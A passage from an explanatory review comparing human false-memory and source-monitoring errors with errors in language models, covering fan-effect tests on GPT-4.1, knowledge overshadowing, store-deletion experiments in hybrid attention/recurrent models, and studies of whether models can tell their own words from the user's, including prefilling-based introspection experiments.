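$$d'_{1} = z(0.970) - z(0.169) = 1.88 + 0.96 \approx 2.8,$$

$$d'_{20} = z(0.988) - z(0.525) = 2.26 - 0.06 \approx 2.2.$$

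So the model became somewhat worse at telling studied pairs from recombined ones, although d′ did not fall at every step. The whole loss came from an increase in false alarms. If only the false-alarm rate had changed, d′ would have dropped to 1.8, and if only the hit rate had changed, d′ would have risen to 3.2. The hit rate rose, whereas it would have fallen if the model had been losing studied facts.

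The evidence scores in the table support the same conclusion. Each score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "old" to the probability of "new". A score of −4.7 means that the model gave "old" a probability of less than 1%, and a score of 0 means that it gave both answers equal probability. At fan 20, its average score was about 0 for pairs that it had never read, and higher than before for pairs that it had read.

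GPT-4.1's result doesn't fit the standard explanation of the human effect. In Anderson's theory of memory, ACT-R, each concept has a fixed amount of activation to share among its facts, and the strength of each link falls with the logarithm of the fan. Going from fan 1 to fan 20 should therefore weaken the evidence for a studied pair, by about $\ln 20 \approx 3$ if the total activation is 1, but GPT-4.1's evidence rose by 1.7.

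Theories known as global matching do better. In these, a test pair feels familiar to the extent that it resembles everything studied. Suppose that a studied fact adds 1 to the score of a test pair if both names match and a smaller amount $h$ if only one does. At fan $N$, a recombined pair shares its object with $N$ facts and its location with $N$ others, while a studied pair matches itself and shares one name with $2(N-1)$ other facts:

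$$\text{recombined} = 2Nh, \qquad \text{studied} = 1 + 2(N-1)h.$$

Both scores rise with the fan, as they did in GPT-4.1. But the gap between them should stay at $1 - 2h$, and in GPT-4.1 it shrank from about 11 to about 8. Cao and colleagues have not yet fitted either theory to their data.

A question's position in the test mattered even more than its fan. False alarms rose from 12.7% in the first 280 questions to 64.9% in the last 280, while hits rose from 95.5% to 99.0%. But position cannot explain the difference between fan 1 and fan 20, because Cao and colleagues mixed the fan levels at random. All the questions were part of one conversation, so by the end the context was much longer and contained hundreds of questions about false pairs. Either the length or the false pairs could have confused the model. Cao and colleagues ruled out only that the model tended to repeat its previous answer.

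These explanations would be easy to separate in a language model. Researchers could save the context at the end of the study list and ask each question from that point, which is impossible with a person. They could then add neutral text before some questions and false pairs before others.

The effect of fan is also hard to isolate. An object with a fan of 20 appears 20 times in the list, which makes its name more familiar. A control for this would repeat a single fact 20 times. The studied pairs made up 5% of all possible pairs within a level at fan 1 and 100% at fan 20. Since no unstudied pairs were left at fan 20, the recombined pairs there must have used names from other levels, and Cao and colleagues do not explain how they assigned a fan to such pairs. Their rates for fan 1 also fit a ratio of about 124 recombined pairs to 100 studied ones, whereas matching the pairs level by level would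 give equal numbers. The rise in false alarms is too large for these problems alone to explain, but the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

### Facts that share the same weights

In GPT-4.1's context, each fact had its own sentence, and external stores also usually keep items whole. When Barman and colleagues simulated forgetting in a store of embeddings, the age of a fact made almost no difference until they added 10,000 competing items. Such competition can prevent the right item from being retrieved, but it cannot combine parts of different items. Recombined facts are more likely to come from a model's weights, which do not store each fact in a separate place.

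In a chapter of *Memory Distortion* (Schacter, 1995), the psychologist James McClelland described how this might work in people. His first example is a small artificial network with one unit for each member of two invented gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. McClelland deleted the connection between a Jet called Lance and his occupation, then had the network recall Lance. Lance's remaining properties activated several similar Jets, all of them burglars, so the network supplied "burglar". Lance was a burglar, but the network would have given the same answer if he had been a bookie.

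Nystrom and McClelland (1992), in *Trace synthesis in cued recall*, looked for the same error in people. In one experiment, students read that a policeman gave an accountant a hammer in the dining room and, elsewhere in the list, that a farmer gave the accountant the hammer in the garage. Later they saw only the words the two sentences shared and had to complete one of them. On 5.4% of such trials they mixed details from the two, for instance by putting the policeman in the garage. With sentences that had no words in common, they made such errors less than 1% of the time. The students gave 40% of the mixed answers the highest confidence rating. The network reproduced these results when Nystrom and McClelland assumed that students failed to store 20% of the words and that the similar sentence filled the gaps.

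In McClelland's second network, every fact learned adjusts the same connections, and no fact has its own unit. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) had already applied this idea to memory for individual events in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*. After learning about canaries and robins, such a network needed only the fact that a sparrow is a bird to infer that sparrows fly. But because the connections are shared, nothing in the network distinguishes what it has learned from what it has inferred.

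Teaching the network something new too quickly can also ruin what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic interference. If it rapidly learns that sparrows are brown, it may forget that canaries are yellow. The remedy is to mix the new fact with old ones and learn slowly. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that this is why people have two learning systems, a slow one in the cortex and a fast one in the hippocampus. McClelland explains in *Memory as a Constructive Process* that the hippocampus keeps experiences apart by using sparse patterns, so that different experiences change mostly different connections.

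A language model's weights resemble the slow system without the fast one. The model's main training mixes texts on all subjects, which limits catastrophic interference. But the mixture is very uneven, so a fact that appears in a thousand documents adjusts the shared weights far more often than one that appears in ten.

### When a common fact displaces a rare one

When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model answered "Kim Jong Un." Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, use this as an example of knowledge overshadowing, which here means that "North Korea" influences the answer so much that "singer" has almost no influence.

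To study it, they trained models from scratch on artificial facts made of random words. The facts came in pairs of groups. Both groups shared most of their wording, but each had its own distinguishing words and its own answer, and one group was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. Zhang and colleagues then measured how often a question from the rare group brought out the common group's answer, relative to how often a question from the common group did so correctly. This relative error rate $R$ followed

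$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c},$$

where $P$ is the ratio of common to rare facts, and $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore raises the error rate as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The law can hold only over a limited range, since the rate would otherwise grow without end.

The error rate followed the same kind of curve when the shared wording became longer relative to the distinguishing words, and when the models became larger, up to 13 billion parameters. An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), had found the effects of imbalance and model size in five existing models given further training on uneven sets of facts. Despite the effect of size, larger models do not necessarily make more factual errors overall, because they have usually learned more rare facts.

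It is less clear that the weights contained the rare facts and that common facts displaced them in the answers. Models see rare facts less often, so they may have learned them less well, and the error rate $R$ does not distinguish between these possibilities. The best evidence for displacement is that Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the right answers without further training, which they could not have done if the weights did not contain those facts. Their method finds words in the question that have too little influence on the answer and increases their influence. It improved results by 27.9% on their own test of overshadowing.

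The evidence from ordinary questions is mixed. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that 40% to 70% of models' wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer. This is weak evidence of displacement, because the figure would be about 50% if wrong answers were on average as popular as right ones. A second result is stronger evidence, because in 20% to 40% of the errors, the wrong answer appeared together with the subject of the question more often than the right answer did. An answer picked at random would almost never do so.

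Popularity mattered much less in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024), which studied errors on facts that a model can state when asked differently. These errors were only slightly more common for facts about obscure subjects. However, the paper measured popularity by visits to a subject's Wikipedia page, and an obscure subject need not have a strong competitor. Many errors about rare things probably involve no competition. *PhantomBench* (2026) finds that models behave much the same way when asked about rare concepts and about nonexistent ones, which have no true fact to displace.

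### Where the link goes missing

Both people and GPT-4.1 accept recombined facts more often when the fan is higher. GPT-4.1 most closely matches the people in Reder and Ross's experiment, whose hits also stayed high. The main sign of the fan effect in people is slower answers, which have no obvious counterpart in a model's yes-or-no answer.

The cause is probably different. Nystrom and McClelland's students seem to have blended sentences because they had not stored all of the words. GPT-4.1 had every fact in its context, and its high hit rate shows that it could find them, but it accepted pairs without checking that both names occurred in the same sentence. The closest human parallel is a person who answers in a hurry and goes by familiarity. Researchers could test the parallel by having the model quote the relevant sentence before it answers. If most of the false alarms disappeared, the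 missing check would be the cause.

When a language model answers from its weights, its errors may share part of their cause with human memory errors. Both McClelland's second network and a language model store many facts in the same connections, and both can fill a gap with what is true of similar cases. But overshadowing, in which a common item displaces a rare one, is a poor match for the conjunction errors of 1992, because the students had studied every item for about the same time. Overshadowing looks more like Schacter's bias, in which general knowledge fills in a missing detail.

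No experiment on overshadowing has tested recombination under equal conditions. Researchers could adapt the test suggested for the word lists by training a model on pairs of invented names, with each pair appearing equally often. They could then ask it about recombined pairs and pairs with one new name. A model that accepted the recombined pairs much more readily would be making the human error, at least in behaviour. Changing how many pairs share a name would show whether interference in the weights was responsible. Hybrid models, which can lose the exact wording of their context, allow a similar test without training.

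## Two memory stores, switched off one at a time

Barman and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-7B's perfect score on the word lists to its access to the literal list, an exact record that human memory lacks. Removing that record from an ordinary language model can't test this explanation, because the model would then have no information about the list. Hybrid models keep both an exact record and a compressed trace of what they have read, and experimenters can delete either one. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev and colleagues deleted each in turn and looked for the errors that people make.

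### A record of every token and a running state

An attention layer stores a key and a value for every token, so its store grows with the text. A recurrent layer instead keeps a fixed-size block of numbers, the recurrent state, which it updates at each token, so processing long texts takes much less computing power. Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba, has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers. The Falcon-H1 models, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, run attention and recurrence side by side in each layer.

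In Mamba-2, a common recurrent design, each token $s$ adds a value $x_s$ to the state under a key $b_s$, and older entries gradually decay. A later token reads the state with a query $c$ and gets

$$y = \sum_s \lambda_s \,(c \cdot b_s)\, x_s,$$

where $\lambda_s$ is the part of entry $s$ that has survived the decay. This resembles the formula for attention, but the layer has already added the entries together, and no exponential makes the best match dominate. The layer can retrieve one entry cleanly only if its key differs enough from the others. Suppose that the query for *sleep* would match its own entry with a strength of 1 and matches each of nine bedtime words with a strength of 0.3. If the values are similar too, the nine partial matches add up to 2.7, and the absent word produces a stronger signal than a single real one would. Global matching theories of human recognition use the same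 arithmetic. Afendulev and colleagues did not examine the contents of the state, so this is only a possible mechanism.

Earlier work had compared separate models of each kind. Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, used short stories in which a character writes down a list of nouns and later reads it again. They measured how much surprisal, which is lower when a model gives a word a higher probability, fell from the first list to the second. For GPT-2, which relies on attention, surprisal at ten repeated nouns fell to 2% of its original level, but only to 58% if the nouns came back in a different order. For an LSTM, an older recurrent network, it fell by about 5%, and only when the nouns belonged to one category, whatever their order. Armeni and colleagues concluded that the LSTM had kept a "semantic gist" of the list. But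 the two models also differed in their training, a problem that a hybrid avoids by having both stores in one network.

### Keeping one store, or mixing two

Afendulev and colleagues split each prompt into a context and a question. The model read the context and saved both stores, then answered the question using both stores, only the attention store, or only the recurrent state. All the layers still processed the question.

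Many public implementations silently ignore a restored recurrent state if the question is fed in as one block, which would make a working store look empty. Afendulev and colleagues found this fault in one model and fixed it by feeding in the question one token at a time. They also require a check, for every model, that the restored state changes the output.

With both stores, Qwen3.5-4B always succeeded at looking up a word in a small dictionary in its context. With attention alone it succeeded 89% of the time, and with the recurrent state alone it never did. With the recurrent state alone, it also never correctly named the word at a given position in a list of four to ten words. A model that remembered the words but not their order would have been right at least one time in ten by guessing.

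Instructions showed the opposite pattern. When told to answer only in French, or only in another language, the model did so 70% of the time with the recurrent state alone and 1% with attention alone. The attention store still held the instruction, since Qwen3.5-9B, using only that store, correctly named the required language 90% of the time but almost never answered in it.

In a second experiment, two contexts each had their own dictionary and language instruction. The model then answered with the attention store from the first context and the recurrent state from the second. In all 600 trials with Qwen3.5-4B, it took the dictionary entry from the first context and the language from the second.

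### Accepting words it never read

For the false-memory test, Afendulev and colleagues took lists of eight to ten words from the DRM material and asked whether the critical lure was on the list. Some control trials asked about an unrelated word, and in others the list really did contain the target. With both stores, none of the six models in the table accepted a single lure or unrelated word. With one store, they accepted the following percentages:

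| Model | Recurrent only: lures | Unrelated words | Listed words | Attention only: lures | Unrelated words | Listed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87 | 10 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 71 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89 | 1 | 93 | 1 | 0 | 86 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29 | 1 | 48 | 29 | 20 | 100 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45 | 0 | 72 | 5 | 1 | 71 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99 | 18 | 99 | 60 | 56 | 100 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72 | 0 | 100 | 32 | 11 | 86 |

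Qwen3.5-4B's results with the recurrent state alone look much more like those of the students in 1995 than GPT-4.1's did. The model accepted the target 98% of the time when it was on the list and 87% of the time when it was not, a difference of only 11 percentage points. The three smaller runs of this test each used 100 lists of associated words, but the published material has far fewer lures than that, so many trials must have shared a lure. The true margin of error is therefore wider than it appears, but not wide enough to explain a gap between 87% and 10%.

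In the conjunction test, the model was asked whether a list containing compound words such as *sunflower* and *moonlight* also contained *sunlight*. With the recurrent state alone, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of such words. It accepted 18% when only the first half had occurred in the list, 5% when only the second half had, and 10% when neither had. If the halves had contributed separately, the acceptance rate with both would have been about 13%, so their combination mattered, as it did with the faces in Reinitz and colleagues' experiment. With attention alone or with both stores, the model accepted none.

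This evidence is weaker than that from the word lists. The model recognised only 53% of the compounds it had read. Every word on the lists was a single token, so the model never received *light* as a separate piece, and *sunlight* is close to *moonlight* in meaning. Some of the errors may therefore come from falsely recognising a related word rather than from combining parts wrongly. Meaningless compounds, like the nonsense words of 1992, would help separate these explanations.

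### When removing a store causes trouble of its own

In three of the models, the roles of the two stores are less distinct than in Qwen3.5-4B. With attention alone, Falcon-H1-7B accepted 60% of the lures but also 56% of the unrelated words, so it was mostly just inclined to say yes. With the recurrent state alone, the gap between the two rates was 81 percentage points. In the conjunction test, it accepted 75% of the recombined words, but also 68% of the words with neither part on the list.

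Qwen3.5-27B accepted as many lures with attention alone as with the recurrent state alone. With the recurrent state alone, it accepted 52% of recombined words and 50% to 52% of words with only one familiar half, so these results show no effect of combining parts. With attention alone, Falcon-H1-34B accepted about a third of the lures and followed 25% of the language instructions, compared with 41% of the instructions with the recurrent state alone, so its two stores were less specialised. Afendulev and colleagues ran these two larger models only once, rather than three times. Access to exact words protected the intact models in every case, but attention alone did not always do so.

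Afendulev and colleagues warn that deleting a store puts the model in an abnormal condition. In normal use, the two stores develop together at every token, and the model has never had to work with one full and one empty. Part of the collapse could come from the mismatch. To address this, they point to the swapping experiment, where both stores were full and came from ordinary texts, and the same division appeared.

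That answer covers the dictionary and the language instruction, but the tests of false memory did not include a store swap. The low rate for unrelated words is some reassurance, since a model that was merely disturbed should not choose bedtime words so selectively. A better test would pair the attention store of an unrelated list with the recurrent state of the bedtime list, then ask about *sleep*. A yes would mean that the recurrent state could override the exact record, while a no would mean that it could cause the error only when that record was missing.

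### Is the fixed size to blame?

The simplest explanation is lack of space. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a model with a state of fixed size cannot copy strings of unlimited length, whereas a two-layer transformer can copy extremely long ones. The limit follows from counting. A state of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ values, and there are $V^n$ possible lists of $n$ words from a vocabulary of $V$. To tell them all apart, the state needs

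$$b \ge n \log_2 V.$$

Storing nine words from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 140 bits, which would fit into nine 16-bit numbers. A recurrent state has many thousands of numbers. The size of the state must matter for a whole book, but it cannot explain why a model fails on nine words. Afendulev and colleagues found that retrieval failed even with very short lists and dictionaries. They note that purely recurrent models, which have no attention to rely on, keep at least some exact recall on similar tasks.

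A better explanation is that hybrid models learn to leave exact words to attention. Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, tested Qwen3.5-4B on questions about texts that averaged 84,000 tokens. It answered 30.2% correctly with both stores, 20.2% when only attention had access to the text and 5.1% when only the recurrent state did. Ordinary further training raised the first two figures but left the last at 5.0%. Lee and colleagues then added training in which attention had no access to the text, so the model had to use the recurrent state. Accuracy reached 22.8% with that state alone and 38.5% with both stores. The state was no larger than before, so its earlier low accuracy had come in large part from what the model had learned to keep in it or read from it.

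It is less clear whether the retrained model would reject *sleep*. Its largest gains came on long texts, where answers often depend on combining evidence, and a good summary can help with that without preserving the text's words. Repeating the DRM test on this model would show whether training alone can make the recurrent state more exact.

Recurrent layers can also hold specific facts. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) replaced a store with one from a matching text instead of emptying it, which leaves the model in a much less abnormal condition. In one of their stories, a ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen, and the question is where the ball is. They replaced the memory in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with memory from a story that used the same words but swapped Alice's and Bob's places. In four of seven hybrids,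 this made *kitchen* more likely relative to *garden*, by a factor of up to 2.7. In the model with the strongest result, swapping two places irrelevant to the question had almost no effect.

The two versions mention the same people and places, so they have the same gist in the sense used for the word lists. Only a record of who was where could have changed the answer. However, the change rarely determined the model's first choice unless Kale and colleagues also left out the last attention layer's contribution. Three hybrids showed no such effect, and none of the seven was a Qwen3.5 or Falcon-H1 model.

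These results support the claim that a model accepts related words when it has to judge them from a store that has merged the individual words, and almost never does when it can also consult the individual words separately. This claim is narrower than "compression causes false memories". A fixed-size store has to merge words from a long text, but whether it merges the words in a short list depends on training.

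### Gist and verbatim traces

Fuzzy-trace theory explains the human error in almost the same way, by proposing separate verbatim and gist traces. In a hybrid model, attention handles much of the verbatim recall. Lee and colleagues found that attention alone preserved 63% of the intact model's accuracy on questions whose answers appeared word for word in the text, but only 46% on other questions.

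Verbatim traces can fade within seconds. Campoy, Linde and colleagues (2026), in *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory*, showed 190 students lists of only five words and tested them immediately or after 3, 9 or 27 seconds of a distracting number task. As the delay grew, the students recognised fewer listed words and accepted more lures, despite a warning about related words. Campoy and colleagues suggest that the students forgot how the words sounded sooner than what they meant. Deleting the attention store has a similar effect on a model's false recognition, but all at once.

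The match is only in what the stores do. An experimenter has to delete the attention store to produce the error, whereas people make it with their memory intact, and Campoy and colleagues found it even without a delay. The recurrent state also controls the language and persona of the answer, as well as holding the gist of a list. Afendulev and colleagues therefore compare the two stores to explicit memory, which people can deliberately recall, and implicit memory, which is past experience that affects behaviour without such recall. This comparison fits the language instructions well but the word lists less well, because with the lists the model answers a direct question about the past from the supposedly implicit store.

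Patients with amnesia are the closest human case of a missing store, but at first they show the opposite result. In *When True Recognition Suppresses False Recognition*, Schacter, Verfaellie and colleagues (1998) gave DRM lists to patients with amnesia and to people without it. On the first test, the patients accepted fewer studied words (64% against 84%) but also fewer lures (60% against 83%). The damage seems to have weakened their memory for the gist as well, whereas deleting a hybrid's attention store leaves its recurrent state untouched.

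The patients came closer to the hybrid models after more study. Everyone studied the same lists and took the test five times. People without amnesia accepted fewer lures each time, presumably because they remembered the studied words better and could use them to reject the lures. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a form of amnesia linked to alcoholism, accepted more and more lures, and eventually more than the people without amnesia did. Repetition had apparently strengthened their memory of the gist without giving them enough exact memory to reject the lures. Other amnesic patients showed no steady trend, and Schacter and colleagues suspect that damage to the frontal lobes, which help people check their memories, contributed to the Korsakoff patients' errors.

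## Telling its own words from the user's

In the word-list experiments, people had to judge whether they had heard *sleep* or only thought of it. Psychologists call this judgment reality monitoring. Chatbots need a similar ability, because a chatbot that mistakes its own earlier guess for something the user said will then treat the guess as a fact.

### How people judge the source of a memory

In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published an account of reality monitoring, which is how people tell memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. They argued that memories carry no label naming their source, so people have to infer it from what a memory is like. Memories of real events tend to contain more perceptual detail and more about the time and place. For example, someone who wonders whether they locked the front door, or only meant to, may remember the cold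 key and a neighbour walking past. Memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the thinking that produced them, such as the effort of choosing a word. Johnson and Raye called these traces cognitive operations.

These differences hold only on average, and errors come from the overlap. A vivid daydream can contain as much detail as a dull event. An idea that came without effort leaves little memory of thinking it up, so a person may later mistake it for something they saw or heard.

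In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) extended the account to every judgement of source, including which of two people said something and whether one said it aloud or only thought it. They also distinguished quick judgements from slower ones. People usually judge quickly, by the general character of what comes to mind. When the answer matters or something seems odd, they may reason more slowly, looking for related memories or asking whether the event is plausible. A person who clearly remembers flying over their old school will conclude, on reflection, that they dreamed it. People who are hurried or distracted tend to skip the slower check.

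The account predicts that people can tell their own words from someone else's more easily than they can tell apart the words of two other people, because only their own words come with a memory of producing them. *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories* (Raye and Johnson, 1980) tested this with pairs of students who took turns producing words while others listened. Afterward, the speakers were better than the listeners at identifying who had said what.

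People also mistake others' words for their own. In a 1989 experiment by Brown and Murphy, groups of four took turns naming members of categories such as sports. When they later tried to write down only their own contributions, about 7% of the words had come from someone else in the group. They most often took words from the person who had spoken just before them, when they were probably thinking of their own next word.

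When people wrongly recognise a word that nobody said, they mostly credit it to the other person. The word feels familiar, but they don't remember producing it, so they conclude that the other person must have said it.

### Six models and their word pairs

Special markers in a language model's context show where each turn begins and whether the user or the model wrote it. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether six open models could keep track of sources in conversations marked this way. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, two with 12 billion parameters and two with 27 billion. The others were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4.

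The model received either a complete pair of words and had to copy the second, or one word and a blank and had to fill it in. The pairs came from the DRM lists. In both cases the second word appeared in the model's reply, so the turn markers on the reply did not show where the word had come from. The model had to check whether the user's message contained a word or a blank, then answer "external" for a supplied word or "internal" for its own.

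When asked immediately, all six models correctly identified all of their own words. They were less reliable on supplied words. Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified 94.4% of them when it did the whole task in one reply and 100% when each step had its own turn. With separate turns, Gemma 3 12B correctly identified only 47.9%. The perfect scores on the models' own words don't by themselves show that the models could tell the two kinds of word apart, because a model that always answered "internal" would also get a perfect score. Gemma 3 12B gave that answer for about half of the supplied words.

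Some of these errors began before the source question, when the model wrote a different word from the one supplied. Ranjan and colleagues call this a reading hallucination, and it was the strongest predictor of a wrong source. Gemma 3 12B did this on 63.2% of supplied pairs when it had to do everything in one reply. Some of the resulting errors are debatable. If the user supplied *rest* and the model wrote *pillow*, then *pillow* was the model's own word, but the scoring counts the answer "internal" as a mistake.

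In a single reply, Gemma 3 12B gave the right source all 53 times that it copied the word correctly. With separate turns, it copied 129 of 144 words correctly but gave the right source for only 69 of them, so misreading can't explain all of its errors.

### After a delay

In the second experiment, each model worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before being asked about sources. It then saw the first word of each pair and had to say whether the second had been external (supplied to it) or internal (its own). Without feedback, the six models were right on 76.3% of the supplied words and 38.5% of their own, reversing the earlier advantage for their own words.

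Ranjan and colleagues see this as an extension of Johnson and Raye's account. An immediate question could be answered from the current exchange. After a delay, they argue, judgements had to rest on the qualities of each item, and supplied words did better because they have richer perceptual and contextual features.

The reversal alone cannot support this, because its size depends only on how often the models answered "external". Let $s$ be the share of supplied words that a model calls external, and $o$ the share of its own words that it calls external. Its accuracy is $s$ on supplied words and $1 - o$ on its own, so the gap between them is

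$$s - (1 - o) = s + o - 1.$$

A model that calls every word external has the largest possible gap, even though it hasn't distinguished its own words from the user's. Its ability to tell them apart depends on the difference between $s$ and $o$. Here $s$ was 0.763 and $o$ was 0.615, both of which are high.

The d′, which sets aside any such leaning, is low. Counting "internal" answers to the models' own words as hits gives

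$$d' = z(0.385) - z(0.237) = -0.29 + 0.72 \approx 0.4.$$

| Delayed test | Supplied words right | Own words right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, no feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 0.4 |
| Six models, with feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 0.3 |
| Answering "external" at random 69% of the time | 69% | 31% | 0 |

The bottom row shows a hypothetical model that ignores the words. It has the same gap of 38 percentage points as the six models without feedback.

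Even a d′ of 0.4 overstates how well most of the models did, because the pooled figures include one that did well. Ranjan and colleagues warn against pooling and calculate d′ separately for each conversation. By that method, most models scored about 0 without feedback, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.0 in the shorter conversations and 1.6 in the longer ones. The shorter conversations tested only five words of each kind, which limits d′ to about 2.8 with the usual correction for perfect scores, so the score of 2.0 was fairly close to the maximum.

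One of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma models showed the clearest sign of a fixed answer. In 376 of its 400 conversations without feedback, it labeled all its own words external, and in the other 24 it labeled them all internal. A model that judged each word by its qualities would be very unlikely to do this.

People also lean towards an outside source when they are unsure, but they can usually tell the two sources apart. The models may have leaned that way because of how this test was designed. It always showed the first word of a pair, and the user had supplied all the first words. A model that judged the displayed word instead of its missing partner would always answer "external". Researchers could check this by having the model state the missing word before judging its source.

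Some of the pairs may also have been missing from the models' context. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models with Ollama, a program for running models locally, and left its limit on context length at the default. For much of Ollama's history that default was only a few thousand tokens, and the program drops the oldest messages when a conversation exceeds the limit. The shortest conversations would probably have fitted, but the longest ones with feedback at every turn might not have. Lost text cannot explain the whole result, since most models were near zero even in the shorter conversations.

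If the pairs were still in the context, the models only had to find the message with the right first word and check whether a blank followed it, without weighing the qualities of a memory. Llama 3.3 70B could mostly do this, but the others mostly could not. In that case, their errors were failures to use available text, as when GPT-4.1 accepted recombined facts.

### Feedback, confidence and related words

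In half of the delayed tests, the model was told after each answer whether it was right and what the correct source was. This feedback removed the overall tendency to answer "external" but did not improve the pooled d′, because it affected the models in opposite ways. In the shorter conversations, Llama 3.3 70B's d′ rose from 2.0 to 2.3, while Gemma 3 12B's fell to −0.95, meaning it was wrong about roughly two words out of three.

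A model that could not distinguish its own words from the user's would have a d′ of zero, so Gemma 3 12B must have had some information about the source and used it the wrong way round. Repeating the answer that the feedback had just called correct would produce a small reversal, because one of the model's own words is slightly more likely to be followed by a supplied word. With the words in random order, though, that habit would give a d′ of only about −0.3.

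Feedback also multiplied the odds of misreading by 3.7. This time misreading was not the main cause of the source errors, since the models also made more of them on supplied words they had copied correctly. They gave the right source for 79.1% of those words without feedback and 53.4% with it.

The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. In the immediate test, they were more confident when they were right. After the delay, their average confidence in right and wrong answers within the same conversation differed by 0.001 points, and which model was answering predicted the rating far better than whether the answer was right. Ranjan and colleagues note that people given similar word pairs were likewise as certain of their wrong answers about imagined words as of their right ones.

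Feedback improved Llama 3.3 70B's answers but made its overall confidence a misleading guide to accuracy. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 34% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure is this low because the model was more confident about one kind of word than the other. Among supplied words alone, its confidence became a better guide to accuracy.

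Relatedness seems to increase source errors in people but reduce them in models. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people were more likely to say they had seen an imagined object if it resembled, or was related to, something they really had seen. The more seen objects it resembled, the more errors they made. Ranjan and colleagues found that models copied supplied words slightly more faithfully when the two words in a pair were related. After a delay, the odds that a model identified the source correctly were about a third higher for a pair it had rated 50 points more related on a 100-point scale.

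The comparison is not exact, though, because Henkel and Franklin varied the relation between an imagined object and *other* objects people had seen, while Ranjan and colleagues used the model's own ratings to measure the relation within a pair. An equivalent test would have a model fill in a blank with *pillow* after the user had supplied *blanket*, *sheet* and *mattress*, then check whether the model later credited *pillow* to the user.

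### Words put in a model's mouth

Some interfaces let users write the beginning of the model's reply, or change its earlier replies, and have the model continue from there. Developers call this prefilling. The markers in the context still label the inserted words as the model's, so it can detect the insertion only from other evidence. This is closer to people's situation, since their memories have no such markers.

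In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first published by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey (2026) used prefilling to test what evidence a model uses when judging whether it meant to say something. Claude models were asked to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced their answer with a random word, such as *bread*. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude Opus 4.1 typically said it was an accident.

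Lindsey then recorded the pattern of activity in a model that was about to talk about each of a set of words, and added these patterns to the model's internal activity. When Lindsey added the pattern for *bread* while the model was reading the sentence, before it reached the inserted word, the model was more likely to accept *bread* as intentional and invented a reason why the word had come to mind. The matching pattern had a greater effect than the pattern for an unrelated word. Adding the pattern after the inserted word, while the model was reading the question about it, had no similar effect.

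The model's judgment therefore depended partly on what it had computed before the word appeared. Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word with its own earlier prediction, in effect checking what it intended to say. That prediction would be a language model's closest counterpart to Johnson and Raye's cognitive operations, because it is a trace of producing an answer and can serve as evidence of who produced it.

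The experiment does not quite establish this. Extra activity about bread could make the sentence seem to be about bread, so a model that kept no record of its intentions could still treat *bread* as a sensible answer. When Lindsey checked, the model could still copy the sentence word for word, but it might have done so even if its interpretation of the sentence had changed. Lindsey also warns that the procedure is artificial and that the results may depend heavily on the one prompt used. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other models.

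Most attempts to repeat this work have used a related experiment, in which a model has to notice an added pattern and say what it is about. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a success rate of about 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, with almost no false reports. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated that test on open models and found that the results depended heavily on the prompt's wording, although some effect remained after its controls.

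Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, avoided artificial patterns by swapping stored keys and values between two ordinary prompts. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, but began the answer with "Haggis is". The model had to finish the answer and then report whether the start had been prefilled. In five subject areas where short insertions reliably led the model to suspect prefilling, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99%.

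They then replaced the stored keys and values of the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 1% in four areas and to 16% in the fifth. Conversely, when the model had freely chosen a food, replacing the stored request with the one about haggis made it wrongly report a prefill. They could produce this false report in all eight areas they tried, though in some areas only when they timed the swap correctly.

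The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model had not judged the answer while writing it. It compared the answer with the stored request only when it had to report. In Johnson and Raye's account, people similarly infer the source of a memory when they need to know it.

It is less clear that the stored request contained an intention. A person who saw the words "describe haggis" above an answer about haggis would also find nothing suspicious, even if they knew nothing about the writer's plans. The model's original suspicion is better evidence for an intention. Haggis is a good answer to a request for any food, so the model needed some idea of what it would have said in order to doubt it. It could have stored that idea earlier or worked it out later from the request.

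### Style, success and hidden tags

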